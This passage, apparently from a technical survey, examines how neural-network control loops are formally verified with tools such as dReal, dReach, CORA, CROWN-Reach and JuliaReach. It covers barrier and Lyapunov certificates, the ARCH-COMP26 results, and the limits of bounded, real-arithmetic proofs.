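| 1,000 | 1.0 | 50 s | 153 s |

The largest network has 100 times as many neurons as the smallest but took less than three times as long. In earlier work, Scheibler and colleagues ran out of memory when they used a plain encoding to unroll a much smaller sigmoid network for ten steps.

One reason is that the query has only two unknowns, d and θ. Extra neurons lengthen the expression for the network but don't give the solver more variables to split. The number of boxes depends on how loosely interval arithmetic bounds that expression, which depends on the trained weights as well as the number of neurons. This could explain why the networks with 300 and 500 neurons took longer than the larger ones. Tuncali and colleagues attribute the slow cases to dReal's search heuristics, which usually work well but can take a long time in the worst case.

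The results do not show how the method scales with the number of state variables, because all 12 networks steer the same car model, which has only two. Tuncali and colleagues also say they had not yet applied the method to real designs.

### What can go wrong

The search can fail even when the car is safe, for example because no ellipse can serve as the barrier. The procedure ends without a conclusion if it reaches its iteration limit or if the linear program has no solution.

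The query on W is also stricter than condition 3, which applies only where B = 0. If the one-neuron car drives twice as fast, W − 2 is still a valid barrier certificate, but W increases near d = 5 and θ = 90 degrees, where the car heads straight away from the line. No trajectory from the initial rectangle gets there, yet the procedure would reject this W and have to find another.

A delta-sat answer may be spurious, because W may decrease everywhere but at some points more slowly than δ. A false counterexample causes an unnecessary iteration and can prevent a good candidate from passing, but it cannot make a bad one pass. Multiplying W by a large constant makes false counterexamples less likely and does not change the possible ellipses.

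The proof also applies only to the network in dReal's formula. Tuncali and colleagues ran their simulations in MATLAB, which may compute exponentials and store weights slightly differently from dReal. This does not affect the proof, since the simulations only suggest candidates. But the software in the car could differ from the formula in the same way, and Tuncali and colleagues assume it does not. It would be safer to include a small unknown error in u in the query, though this would add one more variable.

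### Certificates that are themselves networks

A second neural network can serve as the barrier certificate, which allows barriers that are not ellipses. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, did this for the same car with V = 1. They jointly trained a controller with five hidden neurons and a barrier network with ten. The training penalised violations of the three conditions at sampled states, so it needed no simulations. An SMT solver then checked the result.

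Condition 3 involves the derivative of B, so Zhao and colleagues used a smoothed ReLU in the barrier network. They found that the controllers usually kept the system safe but sometimes performed poorly in other respects, such as stability. This is unsurprising, since the three conditions do not require the car to approach the line.

A Lyapunov function can prove that it does. This is a function V(x) that is zero at the target state, is positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory until the target is reached. Here V no longer stands for the car's speed. If the set V ≤ c lies inside the region where these conditions hold, every trajectory that starts in the set stays there and converges to the target. Such a set is called a region of attraction.

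In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) trained a controller together with a tanh network that served as the Lyapunov function. As in the Dubins-car study, dReal searched for violations of the required conditions, and training continued with any it found. Almost all the controllers were linear, so the network dReal had to analyse was usually the Lyapunov function.

Near the target, both V and its rate of change are close to zero, so the delta-weakened formula has solutions there however good V is. Chang and colleagues avoid this by excluding a small ball around the target and choosing a δ much smaller than the ball. The proof then shows that trajectories get close to the target, but not that they converge to it.

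The dReal checks took less than a second for two systems with two state variables, 51 seconds for a ducted fan with six, and 458 seconds for a two-link robot with four. For the fan and the robot, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so those results are weaker than a full proof.

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found an error in the published code for one of the two-variable systems, a vehicle that follows a circle. The code forces the steering input to zero when the vehicle is exactly on the path, but a vehicle on a circle has to keep turning. The target is therefore not a resting state, so no Lyapunov function can prove convergence to it. A check that excludes a ball around the target could miss such an error if the vehicle settles at a slightly different state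 inside the ball.

### dReal against bound propagation

Newer tools check these conditions by linear bound propagation, which bounds each neuron from below and above with linear functions of the input instead of constants. For x between 0.8 and 1, plain interval arithmetic put x − tanh(x) in [0.038, 0.336]. Over this range, tanh lies between the straight line through its two endpoints and its tangent at 0.9. Subtracting these lines from x gives [0.132, 0.238], close to the exact range of [0.136, 0.238]. If the bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the region, and it can process many regions in parallel on a graphics processor.

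Certificates are harder to verify than ordinary network properties because the decrease condition multiplies the network's gradient by the plant's rates of change. Li and colleagues extended the verifier α,β-CROWN with direct linear bounds on the derivatives of tanh and the sigmoid. They require V to decrease only where it lies between two levels c₁ and c₂, and they require that no trajectory leaves through the edge of the domain. They prove that every trajectory starting in V ≤ c₂ then enters V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. This describes the guarantee near the target more precisely than an excluded ball does. If the verifier finds a counterexample near either level, it moves that level and keeps all the regions it has already verified.

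Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, applied the same idea to barrier conditions. Both studies compared their method with dReal:

| Study | System | State variables | dReal | Bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Path tracking, larger steering limit | 2 | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Li and colleagues | Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
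| Li and colleagues | Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | no result | 76,443 s |
| Vertovec and colleagues | Benchmark, 2 × 64 neurons | 2 | 635 s | 1.7 s |
| Vertovec and colleagues | Benchmark, 2 × 64 neurons | 2 | 1,820 s | 5.8 s |
| Vertovec and colleagues | Drone avoiding an obstacle | 3 | timeout | 25 s |

Li and colleagues report that their verifier is 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, though the smallest ratio in their results is 30. Vertovec and colleagues ran their method and dReal on the same trained networks, and their method was more than 300 times faster on the two benchmarks that dReal could finish.

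Bound propagation still slows down sharply as the number of state variables grows. Li and colleagues' running time rose from about four seconds with two variables to 21 hours with four. For a quadrotor with six variables, they needed 58 hours to prove that trajectories cannot leave the set V ≤ 0.2. This amounts to a barrier certificate with B = V − 0.2 and does not establish convergence. For two other six-variable systems they could only search for counterexamples, and for one with 12 variables they relied on simulated trajectories.

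dReal is still useful for small systems. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, it certified a neural controller that keeps an iron ball hovering at a set height, a system with three state variables.

### Checking one linear piece at a time

Chang and colleagues ruled out ReLU for their Lyapunov functions because it has no derivative at zero. A newer tool, *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), instead takes advantage of ReLU networks being piecewise linear. It divides the state space into the regions on which the network V is linear. Checking the corners of a region is enough to show that V is positive throughout it. The gradient g of V is constant within each region, so the decrease condition becomes g·f(x) < 0, where only the plant's equations f are nonlinear.

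Yarbrough and colleagues argue that α,β-CROWN has more difficulty because it must bound the network and the plant together, and these bounds quickly become loose over a large domain. *Hyperlyve* (2026), the first paper on the tool, reports that the tool was faster than α,β-CROWN in every test. On an oscillator with a 50-neuron Lyapunov network, α,β-CROWN verified the decrease condition on seven of eight parts of the domain within the two-hour limit, but explored 136 million cases on the remaining part without finishing.

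Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. A computer can verify a proposed counterexample quickly, but unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide for every such network whether one exists.

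## The neural control loops that current tools verify

Barrier certificates are one way to avoid unrolling a neural control loop into a long formula. Most current tools, like Verisig, instead compute the states the loop can reach from a set of starting states over a fixed time. Tools of this kind have competed every year since 2019 in the ARCH competition's category for systems with neural controllers.

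### The 2026 competition

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition, which has the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025, including cruise control, pendulums, a quadrotor, a spacecraft and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In nearly all of them, differential equations describe the plant, and a trained network reads the plant's state at fixed intervals. For each problem, a tool returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

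The organisers run every tool on the same 64-core server, but the teams choose their own settings for each benchmark and may split the starting set into pieces. The competition does not rank the tools. Four took part in 2026:

- CORA uses polynomials for both the network and the plant.
- CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Flow* for the plant.
- JuliaReach encloses the network's output in zonotopes (boxes with slanted sides) and the plant's motion in Taylor models.
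- immrax bounds all trajectories by computing a single trajectory of a larger system.

None of them is an SMT solver or decides delta-reachability. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists nine tools for neural control loops, and dReach is not among them either. The list includes NNV, POLAR and Verisig, which did not compete in 2026.

The networks are small, with at most five hidden layers and about a thousand neurons. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the four tools solved essentially the same problems as the year before, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

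### Keeping the link between state and control input

*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure that most of these tools share. For each control period, the tool encloses all outputs the network can produce for the current set of states. It then computes a flowpipe for the plant with the output held constant. The end of the flowpipe is the starting set for the next period.

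A tool loses precision if it passes on only the range of the network's outputs, because it must then combine every state with every output. In the earlier one-neuron example, where u = −2 tanh(x) and x starts in [0.8, 1], this widened the range of the new state, x + 0.5u, from [0.136, 0.238] to [0.038, 0.336].

To keep the link, the tool can write x as 0.9 + 0.1s, with s between −1 and 1, and enclose the output in a polynomial in s plus an error interval:

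u ∈ −1.4326 − 0.0974s + 0.0070s² + [−0.0003, 0.0003]

The new state is then

x + 0.5u ∈ 0.1837 + 0.0513s + 0.0035s² + [−0.00015, 0.00015]

The state contributes 0.1s and the controller −0.0487s, so about half of the variation cancels. The new state lies in [0.1357, 0.2387], close to the true range. Repeating the calculation for the second period gives about [0.0008, 0.0045], whereas plain boxes gave [−0.29, 0.30]. This proves that the loop is safe, and the proof needs no splitting.

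With a single state variable, the tool could turn the result back into an interval after each period and lose almost nothing, but with several variables, a box would discard the links between them and bring back the wrapping effect. The 2026 tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes this simpler approach of bounding each variable separately after every step. Wang and colleagues warn that methods that track only ranges can accumulate large errors when the plant is nonlinear or the starting set is large. POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 instead write the state as a function of the starting state throughout, which takes more computation.

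CORA uses the method from *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022). For each neuron, CORA bounds the weighted input, fits a quadratic to the activation over that range, and bounds the difference between the quadratic and the activation. The result is a polynomial zonotope, a set whose coordinates are polynomials in shared factors between −1 and 1, plus independent error terms. In the example, s is one of these shared factors. The state and the control input keep the same factors when CORA passes them to the flowpipe step.

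On a three-variable benchmark with three layers of 100 sigmoid neurons, this took 2 seconds, while Verisig 2.0 took 196 seconds on one core. (Kochdumper and colleagues appear to have swapped the times of Verisig 2.0 and its predecessor in their table.) The times come from different computers, but that difference can't explain such a large gap.

The type of polynomial matters when a neuron's input varies widely. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, note that a Taylor series for the sigmoid around a point m converges only within a distance of √(m² + π²) from m. This is because the sigmoid, though smooth for real inputs, becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers ±iπ. If the input can go further than π on either side of zero, adding terms to a Taylor polynomial around zero makes the error larger. Chebyshev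 polynomials don't have this limit because they approximate the function over the whole range instead of around one point. CORA can also avoid the problem by fitting its quadratics to ten sample points spread over the range. Kochdumper and colleagues found that this usually works better than a Taylor polynomial for sigmoid and tanh.

### Three loops with sigmoid networks

Three of the competition's benchmarks show what the tools can do with smooth activations. In the first, a cart with a rotating weight has to reach a small range of positions and velocities within five seconds. In the second, a rotating body has to avoid a certain box of states. In the third, a quadrotor has to climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. All three networks have sigmoid hidden layers. The last three columns give the time each tool took to verify the property:

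| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 3 × 20 | 5 s, 10 periods | 4.7 s | 7.1 s | 0.15 s |
| Rotating body | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s, 30 periods | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s, 50 periods | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |

The quadrotor is the most impressive result, because its three position and three velocity variables can each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CROWN-Reach had to split this set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when the ranges were a hundred times narrower, although the controller appeared to work for the full set in simulations. The rotating body is easier to verify than one would expect for a system with six variables, because a proof only has to show that at every moment at least one variable is outside its unsafe range.

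A fourth smooth benchmark, a docking spacecraft with four state variables and two layers of 256 tanh neurons, remains unsolved. Its speed must stay below a limit that falls as it approaches its target. Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear condition, but the starting set also leaves very little margin. The fastest starting speed is 0.396 and the limit at the nearest starting point is 0.403, so an error of 0.007 in the enclosure is enough to prevent a proof. CORA's computed set also grows out of control over the 40 seconds. JuliaReach could verify the property when the range of starting velocities was halved, which leaves a margin of about 0.2 at the start.

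Frequent control steps also make verification difficult. In the cart-pole benchmark, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 control periods. Only CORA verified this benchmark, and only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width, which left about 2.6% of the original volume.

How a network was trained can affect how hard it is to verify more than its size does. A navigation benchmark has two controllers with the same architecture, one trained ordinarily and one trained on whole sets of states to make it more robust. CORA verified the ordinary controller in 412 seconds and the robust one in 2.3 seconds. JuliaReach could verify only the robust one.

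### Different models of the same loop

immrax does not model the delay between readings, so its results are for a network that acts continuously. This can change the answer. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified that a network brings a pendulum into a certain range of angles within half a second and keeps it there for another half. immrax found a violation when the same network acts continuously. For the rotating body, immrax's result is unclear, because Sasaki and colleagues list it as falsified in a table and describe it as verified in the text.

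Replacing the differential equations with a simple numerical scheme can change the answer too. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested their tool CLIPPER on the 2025 benchmarks using forward Euler steps, which treat the rates of change as constant during each step. With these steps, the pendulum violates its property. So do both smooth controllers for the cart with the rotating weight, which all four competing tools had verified in continuous time. The scheme has no error bound, so CLIPPER's proofs apply only to the discretised loops.

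CLIPPER's search resembles dReal's. It unrolls the loop, computes linear bounds that link each state to the starting state, and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. Like dReal, it can split the range of a variable in the middle of the trajectory, not just at the start. With the same number of pieces, this made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set. CLIPPER proved six of the eight properties that hold in the discretised benchmarks. It failed on the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft, as did all the tools that Akinwande and colleagues compared it with, including CORA.

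### Beyond 12 state variables

The largest plants in the competition have 12 state variables. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) report guaranteed enclosures for systems with up to 72 state variables. Their tool, DiffReach, combines Taylor models with linear bounds on the network and runs on graphics processors.

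To handle so many variables, DiffReach uses only linear polynomials or ones with a few quadratic terms. For 72 variables, a linear Taylor model needs about 5,000 coefficients for the state and time, and including every quadratic term would add nearly 200,000. The enclosures are less precise, but DiffReach can compute them fast enough for a robot to use while planning its next movements. DiffReach can also penalise large reachable sets during training, so that the trained network is easier to verify.

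This does not mean that DiffReach can verify a competition problem six times as large, because its networks may model the plant instead of controlling it. A planner also needs enclosures only for the short stretch ahead and recomputes them as the robot moves.

### What these tools share with dReach

Like dReach, the competing tools cover a bounded time and prove safety with enclosures that contain every trajectory. They differ from dReach mainly when a proof fails, because none of them offers a guarantee like the one behind delta-sat. Xie and Alanwar note that a result of "unknown" carries no information, since it can occur for both safe and unsafe systems.

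A "falsified" result can be stronger than delta-sat. When CORA finds a violation by simulation, it confirms the violation by computing an enclosure around that one trajectory, and JuliaReach does much the same, so the violation holds for the exact model. CROWN-Reach relies on ordinary simulation, which does not rule out numerical error.

dReach also prunes backward from the unsafe set, whereas most tools for neural loops only compute forward. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the two directions and reports better performance. Backward analysis of a neural loop is hard for the reason that Scheibler and colleagues gave for iSAT3: a network's output says little about its inputs.

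The competing tools usually do not search over mode sequences either. Most benchmarks have only one mode, so this rarely matters, but the collision-avoidance benchmark is an exception. It has nine ReLU networks, and the last instruction given to the pilot determines which network gives the next one. After most instructions the pilot can choose among three accelerations, so ten steps allow up to 59,049 sequences of choices, and the property must hold for all of them.

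CORA and CROWN-Reach instead tested two fixed rules, under which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together. JuliaReach tested only the first. For one starting climb rate, −22.5 feet per second, the aircraft stay apart under the first rule but not under the second. Even a proof for the second rule would not cover every sequence of choices, because a choice that looks safer at first could lead to worse instructions later. dReach's encoding would cover every sequence by leaving each choice to the SAT solver, but the formula would also have to contain the networks at every step.

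## What a bounded result says about a learned controller

A "safe" answer from dReach and a "verified" result from a competition tool both describe a model's behavior over a limited time. How far they apply to a real controller depends on the conditions under which they hold.

### The exact statement

Take the sampled loop with one neuron again, with a reading every 0.5 time units. If dReach returned "safe" for at most one jump, this would prove the following:

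No trajectory that starts with x anywhere from 0.8 to 1 reaches x ≤ −0.1 while making at most one jump, spending at most M time units in each mode, and staying within the model's invariants and variable ranges. This assumes that the plant follows dx/dt = u exactly and the controller computes −2 tanh(x) exactly.

Gao and colleagues define bounded reachability over a bounded state space, so a trajectory that leaves the declared range of a variable is excluded, even if it would later lead to harm.

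A "safe" result also doesn't guarantee a margin of δ. dReach can return "safe" even if a perturbation of size δ would make the system unsafe, as it did for the heart cells with τo1 just below 0.006. An engineer who wants a margin has to add it to the model, for example by enlarging the unsafe set.

dReach has not given such an answer for any published neural loop. Proofs by Verisig or CORA come with much the same conditions, except that they limit the number of control periods instead of the number of jumps.

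### A loop that fails in the ninth period

Suppose the same controller reads x only every 1.1 time units, and x starts between 0.01 and 0.02. For small x, tanh(x) is close to x, so each period multiplies x by about 1 − 2.2 = −1.2. The controller overshoots zero by a little more each time. Starting from 0.02, the state develops as follows:

| Periods completed | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
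| x | 0.020 | −0.024 | −0.035 | −0.050 | −0.071 | 0.085 | −0.102 |

The loop is safe for eight periods and enters the unsafe set in the ninth. At δ = 0.0001, the only correct answer is "safe" if the user allows up to seven jumps and "delta-unsafe" if the user allows eight or more. dReach's default of three jumps would cover only four periods.

### Extending a bounded proof

An inductive invariant removes the limit on the number of periods. It is a set that contains every starting state, and if the loop is in the set at one reading, it is still there at the next. *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) points out that a solver can confirm an invariant by returning unsat for the claim that some state in the set leads out of it.

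With a period of 0.5, the interval from −0.05 to 1 is such a set for the one-neuron loop. After one period, every x that starts in it lies between about −0.00004 and 0.238, which is inside the interval, and x never comes near −0.1 on the way. The same argument applies to every later period. The loop may also take several periods to return to the set, provided it stays safe in the meantime. Barrier certificates apply the same idea to continuous time.

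*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* takes the invariant from existing control theory. The paper argues that guarantees measured in seconds are often insufficient, since the safety of a cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip. Its method has three steps:

1. Prove with a theorem prover that a broad set of permitted actions, called a control envelope, is safe for all time. For cruise control, the envelope always permits full braking, and permits other accelerations under conditions on the gap and the relative speed.
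2. Derive a formula that states which actions the envelope permits in each state.
3. Check that the network chooses a permitted action in every state of the invariant.

Only the third step involves the network, and that step needs no unrolling. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the method proved some scenarios safe for all time. For others, it listed the regions that contain counterexamples. The theory covers sigmoid networks, but the program handles only ReLU networks.

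The formula from the second step can also run on board as a monitor that replaces any network output outside the envelope with an action known to be safe, such as braking.

Another option is to repeat a short bounded check at every reading. In the loop that fails in the ninth period, a check from x = 0.085 would predict −0.102 one period ahead, and the system could set u = 0 and stay where it is. A car cannot stop at once, so its check must cover the whole emergency manoeuvre. The check must also finish before the next reading, which rules out solver runs that take minutes.

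### Does the 2026 completeness result remove the bounds?

In the restricted logic of Abou El Wafa and Platzer, every true claim that a system can reach a given set has a proof, even when time and the number of jumps are unbounded. This removes the bounds from proofs that a system is unsafe, but not from proofs that it is safe.

Their restriction is that conclusions use strict inequalities and assumptions use weak ones. For example, the program being checked cannot test whether a timer is exactly T, only whether it lies in a small interval around T. Any target the system can reach under these rules leaves some room for error. The proof uses this room to replace each differential equation with a sequence of small steps with a bounded total error. It also shows that some fixed number of loop repetitions is enough for all starting states in a bounded range. A systematic search for a proof therefore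 ends if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the search may run forever, so a long search without a result is not evidence of safety.

The logic allows claims that something *always* holds only if they contain no loops and every flow is bounded. Abou El Wafa and Platzer explain that with a loop, such a claim could express a statement about all whole numbers, and by a theorem of Matiyasevich no proof system can prove every true statement of that kind.

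Suppose the one-neuron loop uses the polynomial x − x³/3 instead of tanh(x), and its timer has a small tolerance. With a period of 1.1, the claim that some start leads below −0.1 is true, and the search would find a proof without anyone having to guess that getting there takes nine periods. With a period of 0.5, the claim that x never falls below −0.1 is outside the complete part of the logic. An invariant can still prove it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the search will find one.

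The replacement is necessary because the logic allows only polynomials. Verisig's differential equations for sigmoid and tanh are polynomial, so it may be possible to translate whole networks, but the paper does not attempt this. It also leaves an implementation and the study of robust safety claims to later work.

### Proofs that say nothing

A formula can be unsat because the model blocks every trajectory, which makes the "safe" answer vacuous. The bouncing-ball example printed in the 2014 paper by Gao and colleagues has this problem. The ball starts at a height of 10 and may bounce only at height 0, but the falling mode has the invariant v ≥ 0. The ball violates the invariant as soon as it moves if gravity points down, and it rises if gravity points up. It therefore never reaches the floor, and every formula with a jump is unsat, whatever the goal. Gao and colleagues must have run a different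 file, because dReach returned delta-sat for 10 and 20 jumps.

There are new ways to make this mistake with neural loops. If a modeller declares that u ranges from −1 to 1, the one-neuron loop has no trajectories, because a start between 0.8 and 1 requires u to be between −1.52 and −1.33. The formula is then unsat, although the real actuator would probably cut u off at −1 and keep running. A time limit M below the control period has a similar effect, because the timer never reaches the value that permits a jump and the answer covers only part of the first period.

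The simplest way to test whether the model has a trajectory with k jumps is to replace the unsafe condition with one that every state satisfies and run dReach with exactly k jumps. If dReach returns unsat, the model has no such trajectory. The modeller hopes for delta-sat, with a witness that they can confirm by simulation.

A model can also block only some trajectories. A reachability query can test for this by checking whether any trajectory comes within a small margin of the edge of a variable's range. If the result is unsat, the range never cuts off a flow. A control input needs a separate check because it changes in jumps and can skip the margin. For a network with a linear output layer over tanh neurons, the sum of the absolute values of the output weights and bias gives a range that is always wide enough.

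Published results rarely include such tests. In the 2014 paper, the quadcopter has both a delta-sat and an unsat run with three jumps, which suggests that the model can make three jumps. The electronic oscillator has an unsat run with 11 jumps, but its only delta-sat run has two, so those results don't show that the oscillator model can make 11 jumps.

### Errors that the model leaves out

The one-neuron loop with a period of 0.5 is safe by a margin of about 0.1, but modest errors can eliminate that margin. If a steady wind changes the plant to dx/dt = u − 0.3, the state falls to about −0.15 by the end of the second period. If the sensor reads 0.11 too high, the controller settles at x = −0.11. Longer delays between readings also reduce the margin, as in the loop with a period of 1.1.

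The model can include these errors. By a hand calculation, the interval from −0.08 to 1 is an inductive invariant of the loop even with any wind up to 0.1 in either direction and a sensor that can be off by 0.02. In dReach, each error would be an extra variable with a range, which makes the formula harder to solve. Wind that changes during a flow would also make the flow nondeterministic, so the user would have to check the assumption about invariants.

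Some control strategies are safe only if there is no error. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives the example of a robot that drives towards an obstacle at distance p. It chooses a speed v ≥ 0 once per period T, subject to p − Tv ≥ 0. In exact arithmetic it never hits the obstacle. But when p is 0, the robot has to choose v = 0, and the slightest forward error causes a collision. Small errors can keep pushing the robot forward even if it brakes earlier, so it has to be able to reverse.

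Teuber and colleagues call an envelope robust if the controller always has an action that keeps the system safe, whatever errors occur within a given bound. This definition rules out envelopes that permit no action. They found that the cruise-control envelope with continuous acceleration from *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* was not robust to errors in the controller's output. After changing the envelope, they proved safety for all time with bounded errors.

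### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

A computer rounds after almost every operation, so the network in the vehicle computes a slightly different function from the one in the formula. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, documented cases in which this difference made the running code violate a property that a verifier had proved. The property was that an image classifier would give the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. In 82 of 320 test cases, Jia and Rinard found an image within that distance that the running code classified differently. They deliberately looked for borderline cases, so this fraction is not a failure rate for ordinary images.

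The verifier in that study used ordinary floating-point arithmetic itself, so it introduced some of the error. dReal rounds its bounds outward and should avoid introducing such error. But *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that correct bounds on the real-valued network do not necessarily hold for the deployed one, because the deployed network's output depends on the order and precision of its operations. In double precision with rounding down, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 from left to right, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. All the verifiers tested in the paper could fail on networks built to exploit such differences.

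Rounding is probably a minor concern for a small, smooth controller with a reasonable safety margin. Single precision changes the output of the one-neuron controller by roughly 10⁻⁷, a millionth of the margin. Rounding is more dangerous when a network has very large weights or when an embedded device uses low-precision fixed-point numbers. With eight binary digits after the point, each truncation can cause an error of up to 0.004.

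This gap can be closed. Teuber and colleagues first prove that the loop tolerates a certain output error, then generate fixed-point code that is guaranteed to stay within that error. *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) proves an invariant of a control program first in real arithmetic, then with explicit bounds on the floating-point errors.

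### Checking the solver

An unsat answer also depends on the solver's code and the libraries it uses. In *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014) report a bug they found while building dReal. With a certain version of the standard C library and upward rounding, the computed sine of −2.437592 was greater than 10⁵³, while the true value is about −0.65. A solver that used such a number as a lower bound would discard valid solutions and could return a false unsat.

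They therefore made dReal record a proof that a separate, simpler program could check. The proof is a tree showing how the solver split and pruned the boxes. Each branch ends in a claim that a constraint has no solution in a particular box. For y = x², with x between 1.7 and 2 and y between 1 and 2, the checker computes that y − x² lies between −3 and −0.89. This range excludes zero, so the box contains no solution. If the checker can't confirm a claim this way, it splits the box and has the solver produce a more detailed proof.

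Gao and colleagues tried this on 916 nonlinear formulas from Flyspeck, a project to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of spheres. With a five-minute limit per formula, dReal returned unsat for 107, and the checker validated 72 of those proofs. Checking often took much longer than solving. One formula took dReal 1.7 seconds, but its proof had over two million lines and took 204 seconds to check.

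*Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) was too optimistic in stating that an interactive theorem prover can easily check dReal's proofs. About a third of the proofs in the experiment remained unchecked, and an implementation in standard proof assistants was still future work.

The gap is larger for dReach, because neither the proof rules nor the test formulas include differential equations. To check a "safe" answer for a hybrid system, the checker would need its own validated way to enclose trajectories. For the Dubins car, Tuncali and colleagues used queries without integrals, which would suit the method better, but they do not report checked proofs. Even a checked proof that the formula has no solution would not show that dReach translated the model correctly.

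### How much the guarantee is worth

One view is that a bounded proof is worth more than any amount of testing, because it covers every starting state in a region. If a controller fails on 0.01% of the starting range, 10,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing the problem, but a correct attempt to prove that the controller works across the whole range cannot succeed. Attempted proofs have exposed such weak spots, including the one in the Mountain Car controller.

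The other view is that most of the risk of a learned controller lies in unproved assumptions. The best evidence is the racing car, whose verified networks were safe in 91% of runs with reflective surfaces covered, but in only 67% when reflections caused LiDAR faults that the model did not include. A network may be especially vulnerable to such faults because its response to unfamiliar measurements depends on its training rather than on a rule that an engineer chose.

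The second view is better supported for systems that rely on cameras or LiDAR, whose errors are hard to describe in a formula. The first view is more convincing for a controller with a few well-understood sensors and a carefully measured plant, especially if the proof already allows for disturbances and sensor errors.

An engineer can also test some of the assumptions while the system runs by comparing each measurement with the range predicted in the proof. In the one-neuron loop, x should lie between 0.136 and 0.238 after the first period. With the steady wind of −0.3, it would lie between −0.014 and 0.088. The mismatch would appear one period before the state becomes unsafe, in time to switch to a controller that pushes harder against the wind.
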